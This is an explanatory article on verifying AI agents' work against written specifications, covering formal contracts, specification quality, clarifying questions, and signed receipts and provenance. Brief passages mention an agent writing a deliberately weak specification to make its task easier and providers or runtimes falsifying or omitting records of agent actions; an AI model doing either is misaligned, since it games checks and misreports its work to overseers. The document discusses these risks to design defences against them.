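# Checking AI agents' work against published specifications

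## What does it mean to check an agent's work against a specification?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision and produces a result. Checking its work against a specification means comparing that result with a written statement of what was required. Engineers, auditors and public purchasers checked work this way long before AI agents existed, and many of the difficulties are old.

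Checking an agent's work involves three roles. The client, which may be a person, a company or another agent, asks for the work. The provider, meaning the agent and whoever operates it, does the work and hands over the deliverable, such as a program, a proof, a dataset or a report. The verifier checks the deliverable, and may be the client, an outside expert, a test program or another model. One party can hold two of these roles.

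The client starts with an intent, which is whatever the client wants, including the parts nobody has put into words. The client writes some of it into a specification, ideally as a list of acceptance criteria, each a condition that a verifier can mark as met or unmet. The provider turns the specification into a deliverable, and the verifier compares the two and gives a verdict. Requirements can be lost at each step, because the client may forget one or word it badly, the provider may misread it, and the verifier may look in the wrong place. The client cares most about whether the deliverable matches the intent, but the verifier has only the specification to compare it with.

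### One request, two readings

Even a very small request can be ambiguous. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) imagines a user who asks a language model to take a list of integers and "remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], that could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. Lahiri says a typical model response is a one-line Python function that keeps one copy. The function runs and looks right, and it does what many users want.

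A client could still have a good reason to want the other reading. Suppose the numbers are tickets scanned at a door, and a ticket scanned twice is suspect. If the client wants a list of only the tickets that are beyond doubt, ticket 2 has to be removed entirely. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap".

Lahiri says that a model resolves the ambiguity using patterns in its training data, while a human developer resolves it by knowing the field and talking to the user. This contrast is slightly overstated, because software can also ask the user questions, and Lahiri and colleagues built a tool that does. But an agent that doesn't ask will still pick one interpretation, and the client may never learn that there were others.

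### Four claims about a delivered file

Suppose now that the provider writes the ticket request out before starting. No number may occur twice in the output, every number in the input must occur in the output, and the output may contain no other numbers. The client skims this and agrees. The agent returns a file containing [1,2,3,4]. Someone who calls that file "verified" could mean any of four things:

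- Identity: these are the bytes that the provider delivered. Nobody swapped or damaged the file on the way.
- Provenance: this provider, and no one else, produced them.
- Conformance: they meet the written specification. All three criteria hold for [1,2,3,4].
- Adequacy: they serve the client's intent. They do not, because ticket 2 is still on the list.

The client holds the right file, from the right provider, in full agreement with the text, and the file is useless at the door.

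Other combinations of true and false claims are possible. Had the agent guessed the purpose and returned [1,3,4], the work would have been adequate but non-conforming, and a strict verifier would have rejected it for the missing 2. A list sent by a stranger could be correct in every respect but have no meaningful provenance. And if the specification had consisted only of the words "remove duplicates", conformance would have had no settled answer, since both readings are defensible. The verifier would have had to choose one to give a verdict, and that choice belonged to the client.

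Testers call the source that determines the right answer an "oracle". Lahiri points out that the only oracle for a specification is the user. A verifier can therefore establish from the documents alone whether the work conforms to the specification, but judging whether the specification itself is adequate always requires the user's input at some point.

### Digests, signatures and commitments

Cryptography offers good tools for identity and provenance. A hash function such as SHA-256 takes any sequence of bytes and computes a short value of fixed length, called a digest. A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long, usually displayed as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, changing a single byte gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. Two people can therefore check whether their copies of an enormous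 dataset match by comparing 64 characters. The digest depends on the exact bytes and not on their meaning, so "[1,2,3,4]" and "[1, 2, 3, 4]" have unrelated digests even though they represent the same list.

A digital signature ties a file to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes the signature from the private key and the file, or more often the file's digest, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the file and the key. A valid signature does not by itself establish provenance, for two reasons. First, the client needs some separate reason to believe that the key belongs to the provider and that nobody has stolen a copy. Second, the signer vouches for the file but may not have made it, since a provider can sign work it bought elsewhere. Both limits also apply to receipts, which are signed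 records that bind an action, decision or result to digests of its inputs and outputs.

A commitment lets a provider fix content before showing it to anyone else. The provider publishes a digest of the list on Monday and reveals the list on Friday, and anyone who kept the digest can hash the list to confirm that it has not changed. If only two lists are plausible, a client could hash both on Monday and see which one matches, so the provider also has to mix in a long random string and reveal it on Friday with the list. Whoever holds the signing key can backdate an ordinary timestamp, so *ERC-8412*, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, establishes timing from the order of blocks in the chain.

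The draft's author has no quarrel with such tools, but argues that they leave one question open. Some payment systems for agents hold the client's money in escrow and release it once the digest of the returned file matches an earlier commitment. This excludes substitution. But a file that misses the point matches its commitment just as well as a good one, or in the draft's words, "A digest is taken over bytes, not over a requirement." The draft's best evidence is the challenge period that these systems add after the match. A challenger has no use for it against substitution, which the digest already excludes, or against non-delivery and lateness, which are already on the record. The one complaint left is that the work was not good enough to pay for. (*ERC-8412* uses "adequacy" for this, without separating the written criteria from the intent behind them.)

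The client can also commit to the specification. If both sides hold a digest of the acceptance criteria from before the work began, neither can change them unnoticed after the result arrives. This would not help the ticket client, who had agreed to the wrong criteria.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can pass wrong work, which is a false acceptance, or fail correct work, which is a false rejection. Suppose the correct output is [1,2,3,4]. A test that checks only that no number repeats would accept it, but would also accept [3] or an empty list. A test that compares the output character by character with "[1,2,3,4]" would reject the same list written with spaces. False acceptance usually harms the client, and false rejection usually harms the provider.

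Whether a verdict counts as false depends on whether the work is judged against the specification's text or the client's intent. Passing [1,2,3,4] was correct by the text that the ticket client agreed to, but it was a false acceptance by what the client intended. An error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard its author used.

How far a client can rely on a pass also depends on how much of the provider's work is wrong. For example, a check might pass 20% of wrong deliverables and fail 5% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 deliverables are wrong, it passes 855 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so about 2% of what it passes is wrong. It also rejects 125, of which 45, more than a third, are right. If 500 of the 1,000 are wrong, the same check passes 475 right ones and 100 wrong ones, so about 17% of what it passes is wrong.

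### Four ways of checking

Verifiers have four basic methods, and in practice they often combine them.

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute: derive the result again and compare | The same inputs and rules, and a process that gives the same result every time | Whether the inputs and rules were the right ones |
| Test: run the deliverable on chosen cases | Cases with known expected results, and a safe place to run them | All the cases nobody chose, and whether the expected results match the intent |
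| Prove: show by formal proof that the specification holds | A specification in formal language, a proof, and a program that checks proofs | Whether the formal statement means what the client meant, and everything it does not mention |
| Judge: have a person or a model assess the work | A competent judge and criteria to apply | Whether another judge would agree, and whether the criteria shifted after the work came in |

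In the ticket case, recomputation means running the agent's function again on [1,2,3,2,4]. The output is again [1,2,3,4], so the misreading goes undetected. A test that expects [1,3,4] would catch the error, but only someone who knew about the tickets would write that test. A provider who had misread the request would write one that expects [1,2,3,4]. A proof covers every possible list, while a test covers only a handful, but a proof needs a postcondition, which is a formal statement of what must be true of the output. If the postcondition encodes the wrong reading, the proof shows only that the function follows that reading for every list. A judge can ask what the list is for and so has the best chance of noticing the tickets.

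Recomputation takes the least effort of the four, but it often does not apply. The verifier can rerun the function the agent wrote, but may not be able to reproduce the agent's own output. *ERC-8412* notes that a model with any randomness in its output does not return the same bytes twice, and that providers revise their models, which breaks reproduction even with the randomness off. Much paid work, such as reviewing a document or inspecting a site, is not computation, so the draft's main distinction is between computed and judged work. With judged work, whoever keeps the grading criteria in a model's prompt can edit them after seeing the output and leave no trace.

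### How much agents deliver and how much people review

When people read most of what agents wrote, a careful reader could make up for a poor specification. That is becoming harder as agents write more. The best counts of agents' work come from software, because hosting services log every pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone must accept before it joins the main code. On GitHub, the largest such service, agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese article on the same GitHub data, puts the number agents started in September at 110 million, about six times the March number.

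Company code was less automated, at least in the spring. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who examined work records from over 700 firms. In March 2026, agents accounted for 10.8% of pull requests and 23.3% of review comments at these firms, so people still did most of the reviewing. They did it more slowly after firms introduced agents, with the average time from submission to acceptance rising by 49%.

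He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Developers reversed changes no more often than before, but He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate misses many defects. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limits on the use of AI tools, so other firms may lag well behind it.

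Open-source AI projects show a milder version. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people still reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But comments per line fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate on those pull requests, and to 36% on pull requests with traces of AI. Some of this drop may be due to the larger volume of code. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, so reviewers who wrote as many comments as before would have spread them over nearly three times as many lines.

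People disagree about whether humans should try to keep up with reviewing the code agents write. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants a person accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM forbids human code review in its instructions to agents. Lahiri holds that once developers stop reading the code, formal specifications are the only safeguard that scales. Bodkin and colleagues, by contrast, consider approval without understanding meaningless, and they want outside auditors to question developers about what they approved. Specifications work for any volume of code but cover only what someone thought to write down. A person who understands the work may notice a missing requirement, but can read only so much.

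Many firms seem to have neither a separate verifier nor a settled standard firmly in place. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. The publication LeadDev ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 14% said their organizations have clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. In the rest, human and AI reviewers apparently have no settled text to compare the work with.

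## How is a request turned into a specification that can be checked?

A client can write down the same request more or less precisely. Lahiri uses the term "intent formalization" for automatically translating an informal request into specifications that a program can check. He distinguishes four kinds of specification: input-output tests, executable contracts, logical contracts and domain-specific languages. The kinds later in this list can express more of what the deliverable must do, but they usually take more work to write and check.

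### Four kinds of formal specification

An input-output test pairs one input with the output the client expects. For example, [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4]. Anyone who can work out the right answer by hand can write such a test. But a program that returned [1,3,4] for every list would pass this test.

An executable contract states a general rule in ordinary code. It can include a precondition, which says what inputs the program has to handle, as well as a postcondition. In Python, postconditions for the two readings could look like this:

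```
# Keep one copy of each number
assert all(result.count(x) == 1 for x in numbers)
assert all(x in numbers for x in result)

# Drop every number that occurs more than once
assert all(result.count(x) == 1 for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

With the input [1,2,3,2,4], the first pair holds for [1,2,3,4] and fails for [1,3,4], which has no 2. The second pair holds for [1,3,4] and fails for [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input.

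It is easy to leave small gaps in such rules. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) print a GPT-4 postcondition for the first reading. It only compares how many distinct numbers the two lists contain, so the original list would pass unchanged. Lahiri's own postcondition for the second reading requires each unrepeated number to be in the result but doesn't limit how often it appears, so it accepts [1,1,3,4].

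Executable contracts work in any mainstream programming language, and the program can check them every time it runs. The checks slow the program down a little, and they catch an error only when an input triggers it.

Logical contracts cover all inputs at once. Languages such as Dafny, and Verus for programs in Rust, let the author write "for all" and "there exists" over unlimited ranges. A verifier translates the program and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. If the solver shows that no permitted input can break the contract, the program is known to conform without being run. The main drawback is the work of producing the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, divides a verified program into a specification, an implementation and a proof, each of which someone has to produce.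 For most programs of any size, the solver must be given extra information, such as a statement of what stays true on every pass through a loop. It may also stop without an answer on a program that is correct.

A domain-specific language is a notation for one narrow kind of task, complete enough that a compiler can generate the program from the specification. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate the English text of internet standards into 3D, a language for describing data formats. A compiler then turns the 3D text into C or Rust code that provably reads the format correctly. 3DGen has done this for 20 network formats. Experts first have to design the language and build the compiler, and the result is no use for tickets. The 3D text may also still not match the English.

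### Soundness and completeness

A specification can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) calls a specification sound if it avoids the first error and complete if it avoids the second. Nobody can list all the correct and incorrect outputs for a realistic task, so Lahiri measures both properties against a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with a correct output.

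- Soundness: the specification holds for every pair (i, o) in T.
- Completeness: replace each correct output o with several altered outputs o′, and count how many of the altered pairs (i, o′) the specification rejects. The score is that number divided by the number of altered pairs.

Both measures are necessary because a specification that accepts everything is sound but scores 0 for completeness, while one that rejects everything scores 1 for completeness but is unsound. A client can apply both measures before the work starts, since neither requires a finished program.

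Suppose a user asks for the common elements of two lists, a=[1,2,3] and b=[2,3,4]. The right answer is [2,3]. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for this task that required every number in the result to be in both a and b, and no number to occur twice in the result. Human reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". But its first requirement is a one-way implication. It does not require every number that is in both lists to be in the result, as a two-way version would.

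| Output | One-way version | Two-way version |
|---|---|---|
| [2,3] (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| [] | accepts | rejects |
| [2] | accepts | rejects |
| [2,3,4] | rejects | rejects |
| [2,2,3] | rejects | rejects |

Both versions are sound on this test. The one-way version rejects two of the four wrong outputs and scores 0.5, while the two-way version rejects all four and scores 1. The empty list satisfies the one-way version because it has no members that could break the rule. The corrected version still needs the second clause, since [2,2,3] has exactly the right members and fails only because 2 occurs twice.

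The score depends heavily on the choice of wrong outputs. The one-way version would have scored 0 with only [] and [2], and 1 with only the other two. Lahiri's tool made up to five altered outputs per test with simple random edits, such as dropping an element or inserting a number, and gave the one-way version 0.6 on the original test data. He says in a later article that the alterations should resemble real mistakes made by people and models. An altered output may also be correct. If order doesn't matter, [3,2] is as good as [2,3], and a specification that correctly accepts it would lose points.

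In the 2024 experiment, Lahiri managed to apply the tool to 64 of 153 Dafny specifications that other researchers had labelled by hand. The scores mostly agreed with the labels, but at least three specifications labelled "strong" were weaker than they should have been. The tests contained mistakes too. In one, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, which made a correct specification look unsound.

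Much of the newer literature swaps the meanings of "soundness" and "completeness". For example, *VERINA* (2025), another benchmark for verified code, tests soundness with wrong outputs and completeness with right ones. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which meaning each paper uses.

### How well models write specifications

Endres and colleagues tested whether model-written postconditions could find real bugs. They used 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of historical bugs in Java projects with the buggy and fixed versions of each program. GPT-4 and a smaller model, StarChat, wrote postconditions from the comments in the code, sometimes with the buggy code also in the prompt. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed every test on the fixed version and failed at least one on the buggy version. Together, the postconditions from both models and both prompts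 caught 64 bugs, about one in eight. GPT-4 with the buggy code in the prompt caught 47, the most of any single combination.

One of the 64 bugs was in a function that wraps text. The function's comment said how many characters each line should have, and GPT-4 turned that into a postcondition that no line may be longer. The code sometimes produced longer lines, but nobody had checked it against the intent already written in the comment.

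A developer looking for bugs would find it harder to get these results, because the fixed code would not exist yet. Even in GPT-4's best setting, only 39% of its individual postconditions compiled and passed all the tests on the fixed code. Many of the others would have raised false alarms.

On 164 simpler Python problems, Endres and colleagues found a trade-off between the two kinds of error. When they asked GPT-4 to capture the whole function, 63% of its postconditions were correct, and the correct ones caught 85% of buggy programs on average. When they asked for just one aspect of the function, 77% were correct, but those caught only 52% of buggy programs on average.

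Models have improved a lot since 2023, but writing specifications still seems to be harder for them than writing code. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 581 problems from the competition site Codeforces and asked for a Verus specification of each. The researchers compiled the specifications into runnable checks and tested them on an average of more than 200 cases per problem. Some cases were "hacks", inputs that competitors had written to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every case for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models scored lower, between 21.5% and 25.5%, largely because many of their specifications didn't compile.

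Agarwal and colleagues then looked at 187 problems that had exactly one right output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The model solved 153 of them in Python. So an agent can often do a task without being able to specify it correctly. These were competition problems, which are unusually precise, and a typical client's request leaves more open.

Agents do well when they are given a specification. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) report in *AxDafny* that their system verified 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, or 92.7%. The two benchmarks are too different to compare directly, but together they suggest that specifications are now more of a bottleneck than code and proofs.

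An agent that writes both the specification and the code could also make its job easier by writing a weak specification. *CLEVER* (2025), a benchmark in the proof language Lean, prevents this with a hidden specification written by a person. The model has to prove that its own specification is equivalent to the hidden one, and its code has to satisfy the hidden one. This works for a benchmark, but a real client who had such a reference would give it to the agent. References can also be wrong. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit of reference specifications in Lean that found faulty ones for 80 problems. For 21 of those problems, the specification was based on a misreading of the task.

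### Specifications in plain language

Most clients will never write specifications in Dafny. In spec-driven development, the developer writes the requirements in ordinary language and an agent generates code from them. GitHub Spec Kit is one of the tools that organize coding agents' work around these written requirements.

A common format for acceptance criteria is Given/When/Then. For the tickets, a criterion might read, "Given a list in which a number occurs twice, when the agent cleans the list, then that number is not in the output." In a freeCodeCamp tutorial, a developer describes his tool, which expands a short request into such criteria and labels as an assumption every decision the request left open. For a twelve-word request about saving work sessions, the tool listed as an assumption that a session's file name identifies it, so a renamed copy would have counted as a new session.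 A client who reads the assumptions can correct this before any code exists.

Technical standards use a small set of words to say how binding each requirement is. The usual definitions come from RFC 2119, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 1997. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD means there may be good reasons to do something else in particular circumstances, but whoever does so has to understand and weigh the consequences first. MAY marks an optional item. MUST NOT and SHOULD NOT are the corresponding prohibitions.

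A verifier treats a violated MUST as a failure. A provider who departs from a SHOULD needs to have recorded a reason, while one who leaves out a MAY has done nothing wrong. These words indicate how binding a requirement is but don't make it clearer. For example, "The report MUST be readable" is fully binding, but two honest verifiers could disagree about whether a report meets it.

Lahiri objects that specifications like those in Spec Kit remain informal, so no program can check code against them. He grants that they make work easier to trace. If the criteria are numbered, a client can ask which requirement each part of the program serves and spot requirements that have no test. If the two sides disagree later, they can at least refer to the same written requirement.

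A link between a criterion and a test doesn't show that the test is any good. The tutorial gives the example of a test for the session feature that calls the function and checks only that it returned something, so it passes whether the program identifies sessions by file name or by content. The tutorial's second tool, spec-verify, therefore deliberately puts the fault named in the assumption back into the program and reruns the test. If the test still passes, it doesn't detect the fault, and someone has to write a better one.

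Some criteria have no such test, for instance that a chatbot must not invent documentation. For these, spec-verify prompts a person to state in writing how they checked. The author himself signed off one of these criteria after five attempts produced no fabricated answers. In a harder retest, the model properly declined to answer only 66.7% of the time. The written record had not prevented the mistake, but it made the mistake easy to trace.

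Software can check some properties of plain-language requirements once an AI model has translated them. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that turned 64 safety requirements for hemodialysis into a single model for an SMT solver. The solver found no contradictions and two redundant requirements. In a second test, the system detected 249 of 256 faults that the researchers put into individual requirements. It compared each altered requirement with the original model, so it would not have detected a requirement that was wrong from the start.

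### Only the client knows what is right

As the ticket example showed, only the client can say whether a specification is right, even when it is written in a formal language. The same problem arises in mathematics when a formal statement doesn't match the theorem it was meant to express.

A model can write many specifications and keep the most common one, without involving the client. This fails when the model often repeats the same mistake. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications that the model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote, eight also allowed -1 when such a position existed. Only five were right, so keeping the most common version would have meant keeping a wrong one.

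Dai and colleagues tried to reduce shared mistakes by having the model write each specification in two artificial languages with different building blocks. They accepted a specification only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. On HumanEval+, the easier of two benchmarks, 81% of accepted specifications were correct in the best setting, compared with 70% for voting. But the method accepted a specification for only about 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and about 9% of tasks on the harder benchmark, where between a third and a half of the accepted specifications were wrong.

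Disagreements between specifications may be more useful than agreements, because they give the client precise questions to answer. One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, occurs inside another word, but doesn't specify the result if the word to look for is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications required "false" in that case. In the other, all ten required "true".

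### Asking about ambiguous points

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for such questions automatically. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly. To score a test, TiCoder counts the programs that pass and the programs that fail, then divides the smaller count by the larger.

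Suppose that six of ten candidate programs for "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each repeated number and four drop repeated numbers altogether. Four programs pass a test that expects [1,3,4] from [1,2,3,2,4] and six fail it, so the test scores 4/6, or about 0.67. All ten pass a test on a list without repeats, so that test scores 0. TiCoder shows the user the first test, and if the user approves it, TiCoder discards the six programs that fail. But if all ten programs had kept one copy, they would all have failed the first test, and it would also have scored 0. TiCoder finds an ambiguity only if the model's programs behave differently because of it, so it may miss a misreading that all the programs share.

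Fakhoury and colleagues tried the approach with 15 programmers. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but most came from academia. Each did three small Python tasks, one with each of three assistants. In each task, they had to say which of five AI-written programs was correct, if any. With no help, participants were right 40% of the time on average. When they first answered yes or no to two tests, and TiCoder removed the programs that contradicted their answers, they were right 84% of the time and reported a lower mental load. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement in so small a study. The researchers had selected the tests in advance so that each would rule out one or two wrong programs. The study is therefore better evidence of how much good tests help than of how often TiCoder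 would find them.

The TiCoder study also shows that people make mistakes about their own requests. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but when participants had to fill in the answer themselves, half of them wrote 3. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program. In a larger simulation, in which the reference solution answered in place of a person, the share of tasks solved by the models' top suggestion rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. Real users would gain less, because the simulated user makes no mistakes.

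Another option is to show the user the whole specification in plain English. *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*, a 2025 paper, describes a prototype chatbot that writes a Dafny version of the request, translates it back into English for the user, and revises it until the user and the chatbot agree. The user never has to read Dafny. However, a model that has just read "sort this list" may describe the Dafny text as sorting the list even if it specifies something else.

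In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) have one model translate the contract into English without seeing the request, then have a second model compare the translation with the request. In one case, the request was to remove the front element of an array, but the translation described "all elements except the last one", and the second model caught the difference. On 362 Dafny examples, claimcheck caught 94.5% of mismatched contracts and wrongly disputed about 8% of good ones. A single model that saw both texts and had the same hints caught 92.3% and wrongly disputed about 14%. Claimcheck's advantage shrank with stronger judge models and disappeared with the strongest. Both methods check against the written request, so neither can settle what an ambiguous request means.

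### Having a second party write the criteria

Providers can be poor judges of their own criteria. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 wrong ones. A second party should do better, but only if it makes different mistakes. Dai and colleagues found that when two specifications in the same ordinary language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time on HumanEval+. Using their two artificial languages reduced this only to 22%, and from 10% to 6% on the harder benchmark.

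Rivals may be better than neutral reviewers at finding faults. Competitors trying to break other people's programs wrote the Codeforces hacks, which supplied most of the cases that a specification had to reject. Without those cases, GPT-5.3-Codex would have appeared to succeed on 77% of the problems instead of 58%. Human experts with less reason to look for faults had labelled the one-way "common elements" specification "strong".

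The competitors had a precise problem statement, and Codeforces decided which outputs were correct. A second party given only the request "remove duplicates" would still have to ask what the list was for. Writing criteria independently is most useful when the client sees both sets and settles the differences, preferably before delivery, because neither side has a result to defend yet.

### Saying what must not happen

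Clients often find it easier to name a bad result than to describe a good one. For example, the rule "No ticket that was scanned twice may be on the list" would have prevented the mistake at the door. Bad examples also show what a specification should reject, which good examples don't. Agarwal and colleagues gave their agents three sample cases per problem, all of which the specification should accept, and many of the resulting specifications also accepted invalid inputs or wrong outputs.

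A prohibition rules out only the failures that someone thought of, and a single bad example rules out very little. In one TiCoder dialogue that Lahiri describes, the user rejects [2,2] as the common elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. That removes programs that return [2,2] for those lists, but not a program that returns [2,2,2]. If the user had approved [2] instead, that would have removed every program that returns anything else.

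Prohibitions are also easy to satisfy by doing nothing. An empty list contains no doubtful tickets, just as it contained no wrong elements in the one-way specification. The ticket client therefore also needs a positive requirement: every ticket scanned exactly once must be on the list.

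## What does a signature on a specification or a receipt prove?

Even after agreeing on good acceptance criteria, the client or the provider might later claim that the criteria or the delivered file were different. Digests and signatures can settle such disputes, as long as everyone computes the digests over exactly the same bytes.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the ticket client stores the specification as JSON, a text format that most programs can read and write. The order of named fields has no meaning in JSON, so a program may open {"a":1,"b":2} and save it as {"b":2,"a":1}. In hexadecimal, the two texts consist of these bytes:

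```
{"a":1,"b":2}    7b 22 61 22 3a 31 2c 22 62 22 3a 32 7d
{"b":2,"a":1}    7b 22 62 22 3a 32 2c 22 61 22 3a 31 7d
```

Four of the thirteen bytes differ, so the texts have unrelated SHA-256 digests, and a signature made for one fails for the other.

Canonicalization solves this by putting data into one agreed form before hashing. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines such a form for JSON, called JCS, which several receipt formats use. JCS removes spaces between elements, sorts fields by name at every level and writes each number the way JavaScript does, so 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Both texts above become {"a":1,"b":2} and have the same digest. JCS does not reorder lists, so [1,2,3,4] and [4,3,2,1] still have different digests, even if the client doesn't care about the order.

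The exchange can then go as follows:

1. The client puts the specification into canonical form and computes its digest, S.
2. The client signs S and sends the specification and the signature to the provider.
3. The provider checks the signature, does the work and computes the digest of the deliverable, D.
4. The provider writes a short record containing both S and D, puts it into canonical form and signs it.
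5. A stranger who receives the specification, the deliverable, the record and both signatures computes S and D again, compares them with the record, and checks each signature with the matching public key.

The stranger needs no network connection and no help from either party. The provider must sign both digests together. If it signed only D, it could later claim that the file was its answer to some other request.

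When every check passes, the stranger knows that someone with the client's key signed this specification and that someone with the provider's key presented this file as the answer to it. Every check also passes for the ticket client's three criteria and the useless list [1,2,3,4], so passing them doesn't show that the work is useful. The signatures don't show when either party signed, so proving that the criteria came before the work requires other evidence.

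### What the stranger has to rely on

Programs that produce slightly different canonical forms will reject each other's valid signatures. *The Vaara Receipt* (Sirkkavaara, 2026) includes a test with the characters é, Ü, ï and €. JCS leaves them as they are, while some programs replace each with a six-character code, which changes the digest. Conversely, specifications that name two different tickets could have the same digest, because JCS handles numbers as double-precision values, which can't distinguish 9007199254740992 from 9007199254740993. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such long numbers as text.

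Even the people who write these formats make mistakes about what is signed. Farley (2026) acknowledges in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* that one passage in an early version called for signing a hash of the canonical bytes, while others called for signing the bytes themselves. A reviewer who built an independent verifier for the next version found further contradictions about what the signature covered.

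The stranger also has to get the public keys from somewhere other than the package. Otherwise a forger could write any record, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and every check would pass. Farley considers a signature checked against an enclosed key worse than none, because it gives false assurance. He added a rule against such checks after a public test of an earlier draft exposed the gap. A verifier can take the key from the signer's authenticated website, or from a list that the verifier's own operator maintains.

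Signers can backdate their own timestamps. This becomes serious when someone steals a key, as Chueayen (2026) points out in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*. The thief can backdate new receipts, and nobody can tell them from old ones without outside evidence, such as a public log that records when each receipt arrived.

### The older pattern in software builds

Software developers had a version of this problem before AI agents existed. A person who downloads a program usually can't tell which source code it came from or whether someone tampered with it. In the open framework in-toto, the project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps for producing the program and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record containing the digests of its input and output files. A verifier can check that the right party signed each record and that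 the files from one step are the ones used in the next.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how much a user can trust the record of how a program was built. Build Level 1 requires that the record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent the build's own instructions from accessing the signing key. The higher levels give developers less control over the signed record of their own work. None of the levels covers whether the program works, so a program full of bugs can still reach Level 3.

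Farley says that when an agent builds software, a chain of his receipts amounts to SLSA provenance at Level 1 or 2. This seems generous, because his basic receipts record what an agent had permission to do. The chain would also need receipts showing what the build steps produced, and Level 2 requires a hosted build service as well.

### Who signs the receipt

SLSA's concern about the signer also applies to agents. Figuera (2026) objects in *Notarized Agents* that most records of agents' actions come from the party with a reason to alter them, either the agent or the company running it. Proposals for agent receipts commonly use four kinds of signer, each with different opportunities to mislead.

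| Signer | What it could falsify | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Anything about its own work | Any step or result it prefers to hide |
| The runtime that executes the agent's tools | Any tool call, if the runtime's operator is dishonest | Any receipt, and whatever the agent did outside the runtime |
| The service that received the action | What the agent sent and what the service returned | Receipts for calls it did receive |
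| A policy checkpoint between the agent and its tools | The decision, the policy behind it and the time | Its most recent receipts, and any action that bypassed it |

A service has no record of what the agent did elsewhere, so even an honest service can confirm only part of the work. The other signers often belong to the same company. If one provider operates both the runtime and the checkpoint, their receipts protect the client against the model's mistakes but not against the provider.

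### Receipts from a policy checkpoint

Farley's receipts come from a program that sits between an agent and its tools, which the agent typically reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for tool use. When the agent asks to use a tool, the program compares the request with the operator's policy. It then signs a JSON record of the tool's name, the time and the decision, which can be to allow the call, deny it, limit its rate or hold it for human approval. The signatures use Ed25519, a public-key method, so anyone with the matching public key can check a receipt offline.

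A receipt can also contain a digest of the policy. The program hashes each policy file separately and then hashes the list of file names and digests. Hashing the files as one long text would be ambiguous, because files containing "ab" and "c" would produce the same text as files containing "a" and "bc". If the operator publishes the policy, an auditor can recompute the digest and confirm which rules applied.

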